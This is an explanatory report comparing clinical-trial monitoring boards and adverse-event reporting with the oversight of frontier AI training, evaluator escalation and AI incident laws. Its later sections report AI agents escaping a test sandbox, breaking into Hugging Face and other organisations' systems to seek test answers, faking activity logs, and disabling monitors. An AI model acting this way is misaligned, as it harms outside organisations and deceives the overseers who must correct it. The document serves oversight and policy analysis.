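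US rules require an independent board only for some emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It does not recommend one for most other trials, because a board costs money and adds administrative work. The FDA's latest revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), notes that boards have since spread to smaller trials and more diseases. The revision is still a draft and not in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

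Board members are mostly doctors who know the disease, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The FDA's draft says they should have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving. The draft also advises against choosing people known to have strong views about the treatment.

A written charter sets out when the board meets, which data it sees, who may attend, what it may recommend and when it should consider stopping the trial early. The members should agree to the charter before anyone analyzes interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrolls.

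Suppose the board for a heart trial with 2,000 patients meets every six months. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators discuss slow recruitment, missing data and dropouts with the board. They leave before the closed session, when an independent statistician shows the board the deaths and adverse events in each group. The report may call the groups A and B, but the FDA still considers such data unblinded, because a large difference between the groups would be informative even if the treatments weren't named.

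After most meetings, the board recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend a lower dose, a warning to participants, a pause in enrollment or an end to the trial. It gives the sponsor only the interim data needed to decide on the recommendation. A sponsor that knew its drug was ahead might be tempted to change the endpoint, and investigators who knew might hesitate to put more patients in the control group.

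### Why repeated looks mislead

A board that checks often enough will eventually see a lucky or unlucky streak. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after each equal batch of new data. The chance that it finds a "significant" difference at least once rises with the number of looks:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
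| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Testing five independent endpoints at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at one endpoint give a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But a board that stopped at the first significant result would still judge a useless drug effective far more than 5% of the time. Trials that stop at a high point also tend to overestimate the benefit of a drug that works.

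In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that is very strict at first and loosens as data accumulate. It uses the test statistic *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. At look number *k* out of *K*, the board should consider stopping only if *z* is larger than *C*√(*K*/*k*). The constant *C* keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. For five looks, *C* is 2.04, so the first boundary is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

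Suppose the heart trial will end after 200 deaths, and the board looks after every 40. If the groups are the same size and the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. The standard error of the difference in deaths between the groups is then about √*D* after *D* deaths. At the first look, the boundary is 4.56 standard errors and √40 is 6.3, so the difference has to exceed 4.56 × 6.3, or about 29 deaths. At the last look, the boundary is 2.04 and √200 is 14.1, which also gives about 29. The required difference is the same at every look because the boundary is proportional to 1/√*D*, which cancels the √*D* in the standard error.

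| Deaths so far | Boundary for *z* | Equivalent significance level | Split needed to cross it | Split needed at the ordinary 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 35 to 5 | 27 to 13 |
| 80 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 55 to 25 | 49 to 31 |
| 120 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 75 to 45 | 71 to 49 |
| 160 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 95 to 65 | 93 to 67 |
| 200 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 115 to 85 | 114 to 86 |

Only a very large difference could stop this trial after 40 deaths. In return, the final test is barely stricter than it would be without interim looks. The statistician Stuart Pocock's alternative uses the same boundary, 2.41, at all five looks. A split of 28 to 12 would then be enough to stop the trial at the first look, but the last look would require 118 to 82.

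These boundaries suit a claim that a drug works. Boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit because, as the FDA explains in its draft, it is reasonable to demand less proof before protecting patients. Repeated looks at the data can produce false alarms about harm too, so boards don't stop a trial after every bad month. They also weigh harm against benefit, so the FDA wants them to see data on both.

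### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or switch to a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on the market.

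The trial's planners were so confident of a benefit that they proposed testing only for that. Before seeing any results, the board asked for a boundary for harm as well. In September 1988 it saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and three in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was which, and it let the trial continue because the trial was still early and there had been few deaths.

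By the next review, in April 1989, the difference was too large for the board to wait. Arrhythmia had caused 33 deaths or cardiac arrests among the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, compared with nine among the 725 on placebo. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo had died. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute did so that month. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when investigators stopped that too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who were not taking it.

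The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors intended. A doctor with 20 such patients might have expected one or two to die over ten months on the drugs, and perhaps one without them. Such a small difference would have looked like bad luck or heart disease. The harm became visible only because the trial had a control group and someone was comparing the deaths.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

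A board can also check what a sponsor tells the public. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease, based on interim results from a US trial with more than 32,000 participants. The analysis included cases up to 17 February, but the trial's board had seen later cases. That night the board told the company and two US government agencies that it was concerned about the announcement. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public shortly after midnight.

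| Figures | Symptomatic cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, 22 March | 141 | 79% |
| The board's letter, using later data | Not announced | 69% to 74% |
| AstraZeneca, 25 March | 190 | 76% |
| Journal article, September 2021 | 203 | 74% |

The board accused the company of choosing the most favourable figures over the most recent and complete ones. AstraZeneca replied that its first announcement was consistent with the fuller analysis. The 95% confidence interval for the revised figure ran from 68% to 82%, which includes the 79% first announced. The vaccine still worked well, so the correction mattered mainly for trust in the company's announcements.

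The public learned about the disagreement so quickly partly because NIH had appointed the board to oversee several government-backed vaccine trials, so the board had government officials to write to. An ordinary board sends its recommendations to the sponsor, or to a steering committee that usually includes the sponsor's representatives.

### The limits of a board's independence

Sponsors usually appoint and pay the members of the boards that monitor their trials. The FDA does not recommend eliminating all ties between members and sponsors, because the most knowledgeable researchers have often worked with companies in their field. It prefers to restrict what people with ties to the trial may see and which sessions they may attend.

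The board only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. But the board's advice carries more weight because the sponsor answers to the FDA. When a board makes a serious safety recommendation, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the underlying findings to the agency. If the sponsor ends a trial over safety, it must tell the FDA promptly. The FDA can also order the trial to stop.

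### Who watches a model in training?

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, under terms agreed when the attorneys general of Delaware and California cleared the company's restructuring in October 2025. Its members have some independence because they don't run the training, but they are still part of OpenAI's governance and depend largely on what staff show them. Stopping a release also comes late if the danger arises during training or internal use.

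Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions than a drug trial's monitoring board. Anthropic set it up so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can influence who runs Anthropic, but management and the board decide whether to pause a training run. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

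Embedded evaluators come closest to seeing interim data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will be able to sample relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's training attempts and the monitors' findings. Apollo Research's access includes records of what OpenAI changed during training. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

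| Body | Sight of interim evidence | Independence | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial's data monitoring board | Results by treatment group, on a fixed schedule | Outside experts, usually appointed and paid by the sponsor | Recommends; the sponsor decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mainly what the company reports to it | Directors, within OpenAI's governance | Can halt a release |
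| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly what the company reports to it | Trustees without a financial stake | Indirect, by electing directors |
| Embedded evaluators | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring data, within an agreed scope | Separate organisations, chosen by the developer | None; they can advise and, within limits, publish |

None of the three AI bodies both observes training closely and has the power to stop it. A data monitoring board can't stop a trial either, but it has a fixed role in deciding whether the trial continues. Embedded evaluators need a similar role. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

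An evaluator's advice can still lead a developer to act. During its March 2026 assessment at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (helper agents that another agent starts) unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. That fix was inexpensive, though, and a recommendation to suspend a training run that had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be a much harder test of whether a developer follows advice.

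The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets rules that resemble the FDA's. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Apollo Research has a narrower rule that bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, shows why such rules matter. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work.

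The FDA's advice against choosing board members with strong prior views is harder to apply to AI evaluators. Apollo exists because its founders take scheming seriously, and most people with the necessary skills have an opinion about AI risk. The Forum instead recommends using several evaluators with different viewpoints and leaving them free to explain where they disagree. That seems more realistic than looking for neutral experts. Embedded staff may also grow too close to the company they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, requiring a waiting period before they take a job there, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

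Developers could also keep their own boards better informed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team that checks risk management and reports directly to the board of directors. The team's members would still be employees, but they could report problems without going through the managers responsible for them.

### Whom an evaluator may alert

Suppose that in the second week of a training run, an embedded evaluator finds that the model has been trying to disable its monitors. The evaluator's next public report is due in ten weeks, and the developer may ask for redactions. Escalation rules determine whom the evaluator can alert in the meantime.

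Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the AI policy research group GovAI, propose that an evaluator first report concerns to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That employee would have to oversee the company's response, but may have reasons to play down bad news or too little authority to act on it. Serious or unresolved concerns should therefore go to the board of directors or another oversight body, possibly OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

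GovAI's team recommends the first two steps now and treats the third as a later addition, because developers may refuse to admit evaluators who can go straight to the government. The concern is reasonable while access is voluntary. But without the third step, the developer's own bodies would make the final decision about a danger to people outside the company. As a fallback, the proposal relies on whistleblowing, with agreements that would protect individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer if they reported a serious risk to the authorities.

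METR's published account of its Anthropic pilot describes no formal escalation procedure. Apollo Research stresses a different safeguard for its pilot at OpenAI: the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Knowing what an evaluator was unable to check helps readers judge a report, but public disclosure is too slow for a problem that needs action within days.

The GovAI paper does not specify which findings should trigger escalation, but drug trial practice could help. A trial's monitoring board and sponsor discuss possible results before the trial, when neither knows what they will be. An evaluator and developer could likewise agree in advance that certain findings go to the developer's board of directors within 24 hours. Without that agreement, the evaluator would have to convince a company in the middle of an expensive run that a finding is serious.

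### No control group and no event rate

In the arrhythmia trial, patients on placebo showed how many deaths to expect without the drugs. A model in training has no equivalent control group. Evaluators can compare it with an earlier checkpoint, the developer's previous model, or a copy that skipped one stage of training, but these usually differ from it in ability as well as in the property under study. A more capable model may attempt more sabotage only because it reaches more situations where sabotage is possible.

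Some medical trials also lack a control group. The medical device industry objected that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance appears to overlook such trials, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The draft does state that a board can be useful in a trial with a single group, such as one that compares its patients with data from earlier patients.

A missing control group also matters less for some harms than for others. Heart attacks are common in older people, so one heart attack in a trial reveals little about the drug. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, is very rare and often a reaction to medicine, so the FDA gives it as an example of a harm that a single case can link to a drug. A single case is also enough to link many AI failures to the model. If a model breaks out of its sandbox, evaluators don't need a comparison group to know that the model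 did it. They do need one for behaviour that has a background rate, such as giving users a false account of finished work.

Stopping rules are even harder to set for catastrophic failures. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary works because deaths accumulate and the board can compare them between groups before the trial ends. A developer can't wait for 40 catastrophes, and the first might be the one the whole system was supposed to prevent. A long record without a catastrophe is only limited evidence of safety, especially since the next checkpoint may have abilities the last one lacked.

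### Thresholds set in advance

Evaluators could set boundaries on less serious events that might come before a disaster. Suppose a developer's previous model tried to disable its monitoring four times in every million training attempts. If the new model has the same rate, the chance of ten or more such events in a batch of a million attempts is about 0.8%. A rule to pause at ten in any batch would cause a false alarm in about 4% of runs with five batches. This boundary uses the older model as the comparison, much as a single-group trial uses earlier patients.

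For other findings, the threshold could be a single event. One confirmed attempt at subversion during internal deployment, for example, would defeat one of Apollo Research's four safety claims. Apollo presents these claims as conditions for continuing development safely, so someone would have to be responsible for pausing the run when a claim failed.

A threshold also needs a rule for repeated tests, because if a developer can keep retesting a dangerous checkpoint, the checkpoint will probably pass eventually by chance. The plan could require the developer to pause training after one failed test and resume only after several passes. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, but the FDA accepts a similar tradeoff when it asks for less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

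Counts of bad behaviour depend on how much of it the monitors catch. The evaluator could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records, measure the share the monitors catch, and set a second threshold for a fall in that share. A drop from 90% to 60% would be a reason to pause even if the number of alerts had not changed.

A drug sponsor is not supposed to see interim comparisons, but an AI developer watches its model constantly and adjusts the training in response. If it trains against every bad result, the tests become less informative. An evaluator could adapt the closed session by withholding some tests from the developer and reporting only whether the model had crossed a threshold. The developer would still need enough detail to fix a serious problem, and the evaluator would have to replace any test used for that purpose.

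## Reporting harm: adverse events and AI incidents

A data monitoring board may meet only every few months, but if a patient on a new drug dies unexpectedly between meetings, the sponsor may have to tell the FDA within days. AI developers have had comparable duties only since August 2025, when EU rules for general-purpose models took effect. The US state laws that followed cover very few events. California's law, for example, did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

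### Sorting adverse events

Investigators must immediately tell the sponsor about every serious adverse event, even one that seems unrelated to the drug. The sponsor then determines which events it must quickly report to the FDA. The federal rule in eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires this mainly for events that are serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the drug.

An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also class an event as serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. A severe headache that passes by the evening is not serious in this sense. The sponsor summarizes what it knows about the drug in the investigator's brochure, and an event is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it or lists only a milder or vaguer version. An event is suspected if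 there is some evidence that the drug caused it.

| Event in a trial | Serious | Unexpected | Suspected | Fast report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild nausea, listed in the brochure | No | No | Yes | None |
| Leg broken in a car crash, needing surgery | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Liver damage needing hospital care, when the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days |
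| Death from an allergic reaction that the brochure doesn't mention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within 7 days |

The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, and the 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies. The FDA's summary for sponsors, however, counts both from first receipt. The difference matters if a sponsor takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies, because the rule requires prompt review of safety information but sets no deadline for it.

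The sponsor must send the report to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. It must also list earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new one in light of them. Filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason to delay.

The evidence needed to suspect the drug depends on how common the event is. One case of a rare reaction can be enough, but the sponsor normally reports heart attacks in older patients only when an analysis of the whole trial shows more of them in the drug group.

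Sponsors often report more than they need to. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow and colleagues, 2016) examined a sample of 160 expedited safety reports received by the FDA's cancer office and found that only 14% were informative. A regulator that receives thousands of reports a year can miss the important ones.

### Finding signals after approval

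Once a drug is on sale, most of the people taking it are outside any trial, so someone has to notice harm and decide to report it. In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily. A manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days, and it reports other reactions periodically. The FDA keeps the reports in a database that the public can search.

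The number of reports reveals little by itself. A popular drug attracts more of them, and the database doesn't record how many people took it. Analysts therefore compare proportions. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction, divided by the share for all other drugs. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total |
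|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 10 | *b* = 190 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 49,500 | 50,000 |

The ratio is [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)], which here is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. In 2001 Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed treating a result as a signal, meaning something worth investigating, if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, and here it is about 32.

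A ratio of 5 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. If a news story about rashes prompted 800 extra reports of rash for the new drug, only 10 of its 1,000 reports would be of liver failure. The ratio would fall to 1, although the drug would be just as dangerous to the liver.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with those found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, which is about one report for every 17 reactions. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospital studies.

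If doctors missed the same share of every reaction to every drug, under-reporting would not change the proportional reporting ratio. But they are more likely to report a reaction to a new drug, or one they have read about, and least likely to report an event they never connect with the drug.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and it was meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Many of the people who took it had arthritis and were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the painkiller.

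Merck's VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems compared with naproxen. The paper also reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, which corresponds to 17 and 4 patients. It suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does.

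Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, bringing the count to 20, against 4 on the comparison drug. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern. A memorandum that emerged in lawsuits against Merck showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. All three patients were at low risk of heart disease, a group for which the paper had reported no significant difference in heart attack rates between the drugs.

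Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cutoff date set in advance, and that it had reported them to the FDA in 2000. The authors also defended the paper. A fixed cutoff is normally good practice because it stops investigators from ending the count at a convenient moment. But the editors pointed out that the cutoff for heart problems was about a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. The trial therefore recorded the drug's benefit for longer than its main harm.

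The FDA added the heart findings to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, about a week after the board monitoring another trial, APPROVe, recommended stopping that trial. In APPROVe, 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly and withdrawn the drug as soon as it had clear evidence. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits, without admitting fault.

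The evidence may have been clear enough much earlier. In a 2004 study in *The Lancet*, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the randomised trials and estimated that by the end of 2000 these showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as in the control groups. A deadline for reporting individual cases would not have solved the problem, because the FDA had received the three missing cases on time and someone still needed to pool the trials and act on the total.

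### What AI developers must report

California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage;
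- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can occur without injury or damage. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same four categories. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), identifies the shorter deadline of 72 hours as a major difference. A developer cannot postpone the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident has occurred, because the 72 hours also start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has.

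The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. Signatories must report an incident even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved.

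| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Legal duty since August 2025; code voluntary |
| Main trigger | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Nearly the same | Serious harm, including cyberattacks |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
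| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

In California and New York, the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another public safety agency. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The European Commission could not enforce the EU rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

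The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission does not consider a serious incident report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Adverse event reports for drugs are treated the same way. The two states will publish much less than the FDA does. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, so researchers won't be able to search them for patterns as they can with the FDA's database.

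### The Hugging Face break-in

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows how long the two companies took to connect what they had each seen.

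| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it has been affected |
| 19 | OpenAI links suspicious activity on its own network to its hacking test |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that both companies are dealing with the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

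OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after making the connection, well within any of the legal deadlines. Most of the delay came earlier, before it understood what its models were doing. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that period and may even favour a developer that monitors its models poorly.

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as one reason that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so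 the incident arguably belonged in the fourth category. It would still have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not explain in detail.

The incident looks much more reportable under the EU code, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general release that month, while another was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's public statement on the break-in does not mention the AI Office (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

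OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's investigation with the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour. Their August report covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore got a detailed outside account of what the agents did, but had to rely mostly on OpenAI for what the company knew and when. Mission Local also reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the hack.

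In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to watch for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the earlier incident in which OpenAI's paused model posted its work on GitHub, because nobody else's confidential information was at risk.

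### Incidents in outside tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

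The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. If OpenAI had said nothing about Hugging Face, those organisations might never have found out.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about where they were. That is reasonable for much of what happened. But in all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and this did not make it stop. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

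On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further cases. One involved its own models in Irregular's environment, where a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. The other occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given the models internet access to make the test more realistic. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models.

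| Incident | Who noticed | Who heard next | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Law enforcement | 16 July, without naming OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests | Anthropic, 24 July | Irregular and the organisations it could reach, 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI model in the UK institute's test | The institute, 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |

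None of these disclosures was required by a duty to tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for making them, and they published soon after discovering the incidents. But readers can't tell how many similar incidents other developers have found and not disclosed, or have missed because they never looked.

### Deciding what counts as serious

Reporting under the AI rules depends mostly on how much harm occurred. Drug sponsors also have to consider whether an event was unexpected, and this criterion would suit AI well. A developer's system card could serve the same purpose as the investigator's brochure, listing the kinds of misbehaviour the developer has seen and their severity. If an agent broke out of a test environment and the card mentioned nothing of the kind, the developer would have to report the escape even if it did no damage. The developer would also have a reason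 to write a complete card, since anything it left out would count as unexpected later.

The threshold for seriousness also needs to be lower. A drug sponsor must report a single unexpected, drug-related hospital stay, whereas a catastrophe under SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. A useful middle category might include any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems and any successful attempt to disable monitoring. The FDA's experience with uninformative cancer reports suggests that the category shouldn't be much broader. If developers had to report every false statement by a chatbot, the regulator would receive more reports than it could review.

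A shared definition would also let regulators compare reports. At present, an incident could have to be reported within five days in the EU but not at all in California.

### Counting use

Suppose one developer reports 12 serious incidents in a year and another reports 3. If the first developer's agents worked for 40 million hours and the second's for 2 million, the first had 0.3 incidents per million hours and the second 1.5. Readers would need the hours as well as the incident counts to see that the second developer has the worse record.

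Drug regulators can estimate use from prescriptions and sales, but AI developers keep most of the equivalent figures private. Anthropic's review is a partial exception because it gave the total number of runs. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret, since four of the six came from a single test scenario and only some of the environments had the faulty setup. OpenAI's account of the UK test gives 19 events but not the number of runs.

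A proportional reporting ratio doesn't require a count of use, so it could be a stopgap. Analysts might use it to check whether escapes from test environments make up an unusually large share of one model's reports. They would need many more reports than exist now, sorted into common categories, and yearly anonymised totals from two US states won't provide them. A developer could instead tell regulators how many hours its agents had worked, divided into internal use, testing and public use, without revealing anything about the tasks.

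### Near misses

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions in the UK test failed and apparently affected nobody, but it showed that the model would go outside the test's limits. The EU code calls such an event a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory must describe any related pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident, but it doesn't have to file an incident report about near misses if no serious incident follows.

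New York considered going further. The original bill could have covered "events that haven’t yet led to harm", a spokesperson for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press. The final law covers such events mainly when a model deceives its developer.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. AI developers have more to lose than pilots, because a report might reveal how they train a model or help someone copy an attack. A confidential system run by a body that cannot fine them would ease these concerns, but it would still need to be able to warn other developers about faults they share.

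### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

California and New York require the developer to report incidents. In the UK institute's test, though, the evaluator had designed the environment, turned on internet access and found the problem. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it but didn't tell OpenAI until six days later. The institute may have needed that time to work out what had happened, but OpenAI couldn't check for similar behaviour elsewhere until it knew about the problem.

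In a drug trial, the investigator would have had to tell the sponsor immediately, and the sponsor would have had to warn every other investigator if the event met the reporting criteria. Irregular did something similar informally when it told OpenAI about its case two days after hearing from Anthropic. A formal rule could require an evaluator to notify the developer and any affected outsiders within a day, and to warn other developers whose models had run in the same environment. The outsiders have the strongest claim to a quick warning because, unlike trial patients, they never agreed to take part.

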